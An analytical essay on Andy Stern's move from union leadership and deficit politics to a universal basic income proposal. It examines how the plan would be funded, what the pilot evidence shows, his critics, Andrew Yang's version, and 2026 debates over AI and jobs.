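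CRFB called Stern's plan "credible and well-thought-out" but urged him to vote for the commission's plan, because the members who had agreed to support it were compromising too. The Nation, a left-wing magazine, also found Stern's plan "credible" but preferred one by Representative Jan Schakowsky, which protected Social Security and relied mostly on higher taxes and defense cuts. The magazine described Stern's tax increases as substantially larger than those of Bowles and Simpson. This seems to conflict with the $1 trillion that CRFB reported, since the co-chairs were seeking at least as much. The taxes for the investment fund probably explain the difference. If they covered the fund's whole cost, they would bring Stern's total to about $1.5 trillion.

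When Stern left the commission, he called the deficit "the issue of our time." In his own plan, he attributed the lack of good jobs to too little public investment, which the government could fix by spending more on roads, schools and networks. He did not yet argue that there might be too few jobs no matter what the government built.

### Georgetown and Columbia

Stern started as a senior research fellow at Georgetown University's Public Policy Institute in the last week of August 2010. He hoped to start a discussion about unions and, more importantly, about how working people could earn a decent salary and retire with dignity.

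The Columbia University center that Stern joined after leaving the SEIU did not exist in 2010, although short biographies often say he went directly from the union to the university, as Illing (2016) does. In January 2011, Columbia announced the $10 million gift that founded the center, according to Columbia Law School's *Richard Richman Gives $10 Million for Business, Law, Public Policy Center* (2011). The university's law and business schools run the Richman Center jointly, and it named Stern a senior fellow that November. Columbia Business School's *Andy Stern Named Senior Fellow for Richman Center* (2011) lists no fixed duties. Chris Mayer, one of the center's directors, expected Stern to help it find solutions to problems "like healthcare, inequality, and workers' rights."

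In September 2012, Stern spoke at two public events in one week, described in Columbia Business School's *Richman Center Events Focus on Tax Policy and the Middle Class* (2012). At one, he discussed tax reform with two professors, including Michael Graetz, who wanted to replace much of the income tax with a value-added tax. At the other, he called the time "an economic revolutionary moment" and said the United States had traditionally redistributed wealth through the market, the government and trade unions, and now had no plan for the middle class.

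### The remedies he tried first

Stern says he set out at the end of 2010 on a "four-year journey" to discover the future of jobs, and saw "early on" that unions would play only a limited part in it. His publications from those years are better evidence of the search than of this early view of unions.

In the autumn of 2011, Stern visited China with a delegation that met current and former officials. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed (Stern 2011), he praised the country's five-year plan and the pace of construction in Chongqing, and argued that America needed its own long-term economic plan. He borrowed much of the argument from Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, who wanted governments to make job creation their first economic objective. Stern also described a technology-led revolution that would take about 30 years, compared with 300 for the industrial one. His remedy was still more jobs,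 which he thought a better-organized government would help to create.

China was a strange model for a former union president to choose. In a reply to Stern, the labor advocate Qiang Li pointed out that Chinese workers had no right to form unions or bargain collectively (Li, 2011). On the day Stern's article appeared, more than a thousand workers in Shanghai were on strike because they had been told to move to another city or resign without compensation.

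In March 2013, Stern and Carl Camden, chief executive of the temporary staffing company Kelly Services, proposed a national minimum wage of $12.50 an hour in the Los Angeles Times article *Why we need to raise the minimum wage*. This would pay $26,000 a year to somebody working 40 hours a week. They wanted this money to come "via the paycheck directly from firm to worker" instead of through food stamps, Medicaid or the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-income workers through the tax system. They argued that such transfers subsidized low-wage employers and taught workers that their work had little value.

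Stern later reversed himself on a central point, because a basic income is also a government transfer and does not even require a job. But the op-ed already contained part of his later argument, calling low-wage automation "a real and growing threat" and further automation "unavoidable." He and Camden reasoned that if a small raise was enough to make an industry automate, it would soon do so anyway, and workers should have the money in the meantime, but they did not say how workers should support themselves afterwards.

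That spring, Stern (2013) defended unions in *Unions & Civic Engagement*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He listed new technology among the causes of their decline but put more weight on employers' campaigns against them and on weak labor law. He cited an estimate that raising union density by ten percentage points would add $1,479 to the income of a typical middle-class household. He also argued that the world economy did not make inequality inevitable, because European countries with strong unions "faced the same globalization and technology challenges" but had less inequality.

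More than two years into his four-year inquiry, Stern was still arguing in print that strong unions could limit technology's effect on incomes. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he saw early on that technology would push unions to the margins, though he may have had private doubts while defending unions against Republican governors who were trying to restrict them.

Stern seems to have taken up basic income later. Neither the 2011 nor the 2013 op-ed mentions it, and Illing, who interviewed him in October 2016, wrote that Stern had been arguing for it "for the last year or so." This suggests he began advocating it publicly in about 2015, shortly after the four years ended. He therefore probably changed his mind between the spring of 2013 and 2015, although the only evidence linking the change to the inquiry is his own recollection.

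### The inquiry behind the book

Stern's book recounts conversations with engineers, investors, business leaders and laborers, which according to Upworthy all pointed toward a universal basic income. He chose and arranged them after he had reached his conclusion, so their agreement is not strong evidence for it. In one scene, at a fundraiser attended mainly by billionaires, one of them says that "the guillotine is just around the corner," and the others nod instead of laughing, according to BuzzFeed News. Stern told BuzzFeed News in a June 2016 interview about the book that many wealthy people would not necessarily oppose a basic income, because they would pay for stability.

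It is harder to tell what Stern read at the time. When promoting the book, he relied on two forecasts that Columbia Business School describes as roughly matching. In 2013 two Oxford researchers estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation, and the McKinsey Global Institute later found that existing technology could automate more than 45% of the work Americans do. But the Oxford figure measures jobs, while McKinsey's measures tasks within jobs. If software can do 45% of a bookkeeper's tasks, a firm might dismiss some bookkeepers or keep them all and give them other work. McKinsey published its figure only in late 2015, too late to have changed Stern's mind. The Oxford study could have changed it, since it appeared a few months after his essay defending unions.

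### From bargaining to basic income

Stern's eventual argument starts with the fragmentation of work. Temporary and freelance workers have more flexibility than employees but less security and less leverage over the people who hire them. On The Diane Rehm Show he said that "all the net job growth since 2005" had been in such work, though a month earlier he had told BuzzFeed News that it was "most." Even the weaker claim now looks doubtful. Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, the economists whose survey is the usual source for it, concluded in 2019 that such work had grown much less than they first thought.

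Automation reduces the number of full-time jobs, and so the number of people who pay union dues. Suppose a union represents all 1,000 security guards in a city. Employers replace 400 of them with cameras and rehire another 300 as independent contractors, who have no right to unionize under federal labor law. Only 300 members still pay dues. If they strike, the cameras and contractors keep working, so employers have less reason to settle. This is Stern's old point about organizing a whole market, except that the competition now comes from machines and contractors instead of nonunion firms.

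If bargaining reaches fewer and fewer people, a higher union wage does little for everyone else. Stern thought a higher minimum wage had the same limitation, since it does not help people without an employer. He concluded that at least part of people's income should not depend on having a job. The Nation's *At Labor's Crossroads* quotes him as no longer seeing unions as the "only or even best way" to get American workers what would matter most to them in 25 years. On the radio he said, more mildly, that he had once thought unions were "the way" and now thought they were "a way."

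Stern did not think a basic income had to replace bargaining, and told BuzzFeed News that it could serve as "a permanent strike fund." A union normally supports strikers from its own savings, and an employer can try to hold out until the money is gone. A monthly payment from the government could let workers strike for longer, even if they had no union.

This reasoning does not explain why the payment should go to everyone without conditions. Stern drew on his first job to make that case. He told BuzzFeed News that as a welfare caseworker in his twenties, he had to make applicants prove they had looked for three jobs and inspect their homes before he could give them money, which he found demeaning. The memory is plausible, but he was recalling it some forty years later, and the experience evidently had not stopped him from preferring paychecks to transfers in 2013.

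Stern's premises about jobs and unions could also support other remedies, such as having the government hire people directly, as it did in the 1930s. On The Diane Rehm Show, about a year after he began campaigning for a basic income, Stern called this a "reasonable alternative" but worried that it would give white men the better-paid construction work and leave caring jobs to women and people of color. He wanted someone to work out what such a program would cost and whether a basic income was the better idea.

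## Stern's campaign for a universal basic income, 2016–2026

Stern published *Raising the Floor*, written with the journalist Lee Kravitz, in June 2016. The book proposes that the federal government pay $1,000 a month to every American aged 18 to 64, whether or not they work. That comes to $12,000 a year, roughly the official poverty line for one person. People over 65 who get less than $1,000 a month from Social Security could switch to the basic income, according to Hemel's critical but sympathetic review, *Bringing the Basic Income Back to Earth*. Stern left out children because he thought paying them would be too complicated. He also left out non-citizens, telling The Diane Rehm Show that he did not want to take on every possible argument at once.

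He meant the payment to supplement wages, not replace them. In *Here's Why Everyone Should Get a Basic Income*, an extract from the book, Stern and Kravitz (2016) argue that it would raise the pay of unskilled workers, because they would face less competition from people who have to accept any job. They also expect the economy to grow, because an extra dollar adds about $1.21 to it when paid to a low-wage worker and only 39 cents when paid to a high earner. Hemel doubts that the effect would be so simple, because ending food stamps would take money from the people most likely to spend it, and a value-added tax (VAT) would discourage spending generally.

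### Paying for it

About 200 million people in the United States were between 18 and 64 in 2016, and paying each of them $12,000 a year would have cost $2.4 trillion annually. Excluding nearly 20 million non-citizens reduces that to about $2.2 trillion, before any payments to older people. According to Collins (2017), in *The Case for a Universal Basic Income*, Stern's estimate ranged from $1.75 trillion to $2.5 trillion. At $12,000 each, the lower figure would cover fewer than 150 million people.

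Stern offered various options for raising the money, several of which he had suggested in his 2010 budget plan. On the radio, he counted on about $500 billion from existing welfare programs, $1.3 trillion from tax expenditures and up to $200 billion from a tax on financial transactions. The table uses these figures to show how much the total depends on the share of tax expenditures that Congress could recover.

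| $ billion a year | All tax expenditures | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing programs | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Tax expenditures | 1,300 | 650 | 325 |
| Transaction tax | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,350 | 1,025 |
| Gap, at a cost of 2,200 | 200 | 850 | 1,175 |

Recovering half of the revenue lost to tax expenditures would be an achievement. Stern said in an Intelligence Squared U.S. debate (2017) that he would end only some of them, and he seemed to exempt health care, where the tax break for employer insurance is one of the largest. Homeowners would fight to keep the mortgage deduction.

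A VAT would have to fill most of the gap. Collins says a VAT could raise between $650 billion and $1.3 trillion, and Hemel reports that Stern had a rate of 5% to 10% in mind. But Americans spent just under $13 trillion on consumption in 2016, so raising $1.3 trillion would take a 10% tax on practically all of it, including rent and medical care. A 10% tax on only half of that spending would raise around $640 billion, and the plan in the middle column would still be about $200 billion short.

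These gross figures overstate the burden somewhat, because many people would in effect pay for their own basic income. Someone who received $12,000 and paid $9,000 more in tax would be only $3,000 better off, and Stern relied on taxes to take money back from the well-off in this way. The government would still have to collect the full amount. Econlib, a free-market economics site, calculated that even a $10,000 payment to every adult would have required 45.7% more tax revenue in 2015, with every means-tested program abolished.

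Soon after the book appeared, the Forbes columnist Ralph Benko argued that cashing out $1 trillion of welfare programs would get Stern less than halfway to $10,000 a person. He made the argument in *Former SEIU President Andy Stern Dips His Toe Into The 2020 Presidential* (2016), a column reposted elsewhere. When Diane Rehm put this to him, Stern called it "fuzzy math" that counted children and retirees. Benko's calculation apparently included neither group, since he describes the plan as covering people aged 18 to 64, and $1 trillion shared among 200 million people is $5,000 each. Benko did misstate the payment as $10,000 instead of $12,000, which made the gap look smaller than it was.

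At the 2017 debate Stern faced the same objection from Jason Furman, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Furman said basic income proposals "violate the laws of arithmetic." He put existing income support, apart from Social Security, at about $300 billion a year, below the $500 billion Stern was counting on. When Furman asked where the money would come from, Stern first called that "a different question." He later pointed out that the country had found $4 trillion for quantitative easing and $1 trillion for economic stimulus. But in quantitative easing the Federal Reserve bought bonds, which it could later sell, and the stimulus was temporary, whereas a basic income would cost about $2 trillion every year.

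Critics on both the left and the right objected to his choice of taxes. In the book, Stern advises progressives to avoid "soak the rich" rhetoric but also suggests a 1.5% tax on personal wealth above $1 million. Benko thought Stern was planning to tax both the rich and the middle class heavily. Collins, writing from the left, complained that the plan did too little about concentrated wealth and wondered whether Stern was trying to keep his allies in Silicon Valley happy.

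### Who would lose

Even a fully funded plan could leave some poor families worse off, depending on which programs it replaced. Hemel's figures for a single parent with two children include average food stamps of about $4,500, the maximum earned income tax credit of $5,572 and child tax credits of up to $2,000, which add up to $12,072. If Stern's plan replaced all three, the parent would get $12,000 in return, a small loss even before counting any lost help with rent or child care. A childless adult who receives little from the government now would gain nearly the whole $12,000.

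Jared Bernstein, Furman's partner in the debate and formerly Vice President Biden's chief economist, argued that existing programs already lifted 40 million people out of poverty, and that Stern would take some of their money and give it to people who did not need it. Stern answered several times that 43 million Americans were poor and that $12,000 each would end their poverty. But about a third of them were children, who would get nothing under his plan. The parent in Hemel's example needed $24,216 to clear the poverty line in 2014. Stern's debating partner, the libertarian writer Charles Murray, said the old and new benefits were worth about the same to single mothers.

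Stern had a better reply when an audience member asked whether conservatives might abolish the programs and never fund the replacement. He said he would accept the change only as a single package. He had also told Rehm that any adjustment must leave people better off, but if he meant that literally, he would have to keep some of the programs whose money he was counting on. Hemel suggests including children instead. For the same cost, the government could pay $724 a month for each household member under 65, or $2,172 for the family of three.

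Restricting the payment to poor people would be far cheaper. Stern rejected this, arguing that politicians cut programs for the poor and protect those, such as Social Security, that benefit everyone. Furman replied that since the early 1970s Congress had cut Social Security twice and never raised it, but had expanded the earned income tax credit eight times. That is strong evidence against Stern's claim, but the credit goes only to people who work, a condition Stern wanted to drop.

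### The experiments he cited

Stern supported his case with trials abroad, but his account of them is not very reliable. In the extract on the World Bank's blog, he writes that poverty disappeared in Dauphin, a small Canadian town, during an experiment in the 1970s, and that only adolescents and new mothers worked less. Families would get a full payment under Stern's plan, but Dauphin's guaranteed income shrank by 50 cents for every dollar a family earned, so most families there received less than the full amount. The economist Evelyn Forget found in 2011 that hospitalizations had fallen by 8.5% relative to a comparison group. But in 2017, after Stern's book came out, the sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that participation in the labor market had fallen by about 11 percentage points, a much larger effect than Stern described.

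Stern reports that in Otjivero, a poor settlement in Namibia, the share of underweight children fell from 42% to 10% and average income grew by 39% beyond the grant itself. He refers to the government paying the grants, but the money came from a coalition of churches, unions and other groups that was campaigning for a national basic income. The coalition also evaluated the experiment, without a comparison village. The grants very likely helped families who had almost no money, but their effect cannot be separated from that of other changes during those two years.

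Stern also wrote that Finland had set aside €20 billion for its pilot, almost certainly meaning €20 million, and told Rehm that the pilot would cover 8,000 people. It paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people in 2017 and 2018, so €20 billion would have come to €10 million each. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but a change in the rules for unemployment benefits makes that small difference hard to interpret.

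He made a similar mistake about President Nixon's guaranteed income, which passed the House in 1970. Stern said on the radio that it would have paid each American $10,000 a year. Hemel gives the amounts as $500 per parent and $300 per child, or $3,106 and $1,864 in 2016 dollars. A family of four would have received $9,940, so Stern seems to have applied the figure for a family to each person.

In January 2016 the startup investor Y Combinator began a research project on basic income, according to *Money for Nothing* (Partridge, 2016). The project became OpenResearch, which later ran a better test of Stern's proposal. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The participants were 21 to 40 years old when they enrolled.

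Stern had told Rehm that all the evidence so far contradicted the idea that people would work less. OpenResearch's first results, published in July 2024, showed a modest reduction in work. Recipients were two percentage points less likely to be employed than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less, or around eight working days a year. Their annual income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 lower, so they kept most of the $12,000. A later version of the study put the losses somewhat higher. Stress and food insecurity improved at first, but the gains faded. The money changed recipients' lives less than Stern's accounts of Dauphin and Otjivero might suggest.

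Hoynes and Rothstein, economists at Berkeley, argue that pilots will do little to settle the main questions about basic income. A trial that gives money to 1,000 people does not change wages or prices in their city or raise anyone's taxes. Murray also pointed out that people who know the money will stop in a few years may not behave like people who can rely on it for life.

### Jobs and the driverless truck

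Furman's other main argument in 2017 was that people had long been predicting the end of work. About 70% of Americans had worked on farms in the 19th century, but by 2017 less than 2% could feed the country, and unemployment was below 5%. Stern replied that economists tried to predict the future from old data, and that most people had also laughed at the idea of President Trump. This shows that forecasts can be wrong, but that applies equally to Stern's. He also told the audience that 47% of American jobs "will be lost," although the Oxford estimate was only for jobs at risk and, as Hemel points out, gave no definite date.

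The two men disagreed partly about timing. Asked what he would do if automation pushed unemployment to Depression levels, Furman joked that he would let the robots design the basic income. He also said that AI could not negotiate or talk to a lawyer's clients, a claim that looks much less plausible now.

Stern's most specific forecast was about trucks. "I think the tipping point will be driverless trucks," he told BuzzFeed News in June 2016. He said there were 3.5 million drivers and another 6.8 million people in businesses that depended on them, such as repair shops, insurance and rest stops, and he imagined two or three million people losing their jobs. By the debate he was saying that trucking itself employed more than 7 million.

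The number of heavy-truck drivers rose instead, from about 1.7 million in 2016 to about 2 million in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but driverless trucks have not yet caused the crisis. The national unemployment rate was 4.1% in November 2026, according to Sperling's *On AI* (2026). If two or three million people had lost their jobs and not found others, the rate would have been more than a percentage point higher. The national rate could still hide smaller losses among drivers, and Stern told the 2017 audience to expect the disruption within 20 years, or by 2037.

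By 2026 worry about AI was much more widespread among Americans. Sperling cites a poll in which 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities. Stern had foreseen some of this. He had told BuzzFeed News that software would replace accountants, bookkeepers and financial analysts, and that a public works program of construction and elder care would suit those workers poorly.

### From the book to Andrew Yang

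Stern planned a political campaign as well as a book. Partridge reports that he hoped, by 2020, to back supporters of basic income in primaries for all 535 seats in Congress and to put measures on the ballot in 23 states. Benko thought Stern was also hinting at a run for president.

Swiss voters rejected a basic income by 77% to 23% in June 2016. In *Switzerland's UBI Referendum Points The Way To Making A Jobless Future Work* (2016), Stern took comfort from a poll showing that many Swiss expected one within 15 to 25 years. At the 2017 debate, support in the hall for a basic income fell from 35% to 31%, while opposition rose from 20% to 61%. Among an online audience, support rose from 49% to 53% and opposition from 19% to 42%, according to BIEN, a network of basic income researchers and advocates. Neither audience was representative, but in both, Furman and Bernstein won over many more people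 than Stern and Murray did.

By then Stern had become a senior fellow at the Economic Security Project, a group founded in late 2016 to support research and experiments with cash payments. Open to Debate's short biography, *Andrew Stern*, lists the position but does not describe his work there. Natalie Foster, one of the group's founders, hosted a conversation between Stern and Elizabeth Rhodes, the head of Y Combinator's experiments, in O'Reilly's *Is it time for a universal basic income?*

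Stern's clearest influence was on Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. In his 2018 book *The War on Normal People*, Yang proposed $12,000 a year for Americans aged 18 to 64 and credited the plan to *Raising the Floor*. He also kept Stern's proposal to require a supermajority in Congress to change the amount, which Benko had dismissed because one Congress cannot bind the next. As a candidate, Yang extended the payment to everyone over 18, called it the Freedom Dividend and made a 10% VAT a main source of funding. By the time he dropped out in February 2020, he had made the idea much better known than Stern had.

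More than two dozen cities, including Los Angeles and Chicago, were exploring regular payments to low-income residents when Yang debated basic income at Stanford, according to SIEPR's *Stanford forum explores promises, pitfalls of basic income*. These programs did not require recipients to have a job, but they lacked the universality that Stern had defended most firmly against Furman and Bernstein.

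### Jobs, dividends and bargaining in 2026

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, argues that the answer to AI should be full employment. He opposes both basic income and newer proposals for an "AI dividend," which would give everyone an equal share of the industry's gains. He thinks such plans undervalue the purpose and social connection people get from work and would use up money the government could spend on creating jobs. Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him in the 1930s that sending checks to the unemployed could be cheaper than employing them, but he chose jobs. Sperling adds that men who joined one of the resulting programs, the Civilian Conservation Corps, earned 4.6% more over their lives.

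Bernstein had made a similar case to Stern in 2017, proposing a guaranteed job at a living wage for anyone able to work. Stern replied that a basic income could supplement work and would also reach people doing unpaid work, such as women looking after children or parents. Sperling now wants to recognize and pay for much of that care too. The remaining disagreement is over people who do neither paid work nor care, and over what gives workers leverage. Full employment lets workers leave a bad job because another employer wants them, while a basic income gives them $1,000 a month to live on, which will not last long for anyone with children or a big-city rent. Bernstein thought it would keep a striker going for about a month.

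A news search found no statement by Stern on AI since 2023, so it is unclear whether he would answer Sperling the same way today.

Many union leaders still hope to influence AI through bargaining. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, which the SEIU rejoined in 2025, has been telling companies that unions can help them succeed with AI (Brady, 2026, *Can unions power the AI economy?*). *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that leaders who embrace the technology are meeting resistance from rank-and-file members.

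*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would support displaced workers and also strengthen unions. Workers who lost their jobs would then have contact with a union when they no longer had an employer to connect them to one. Stern's plan would give those workers money without that contact. They could use it as a strike fund, as he hoped, but they would still need someone to organize the strike.
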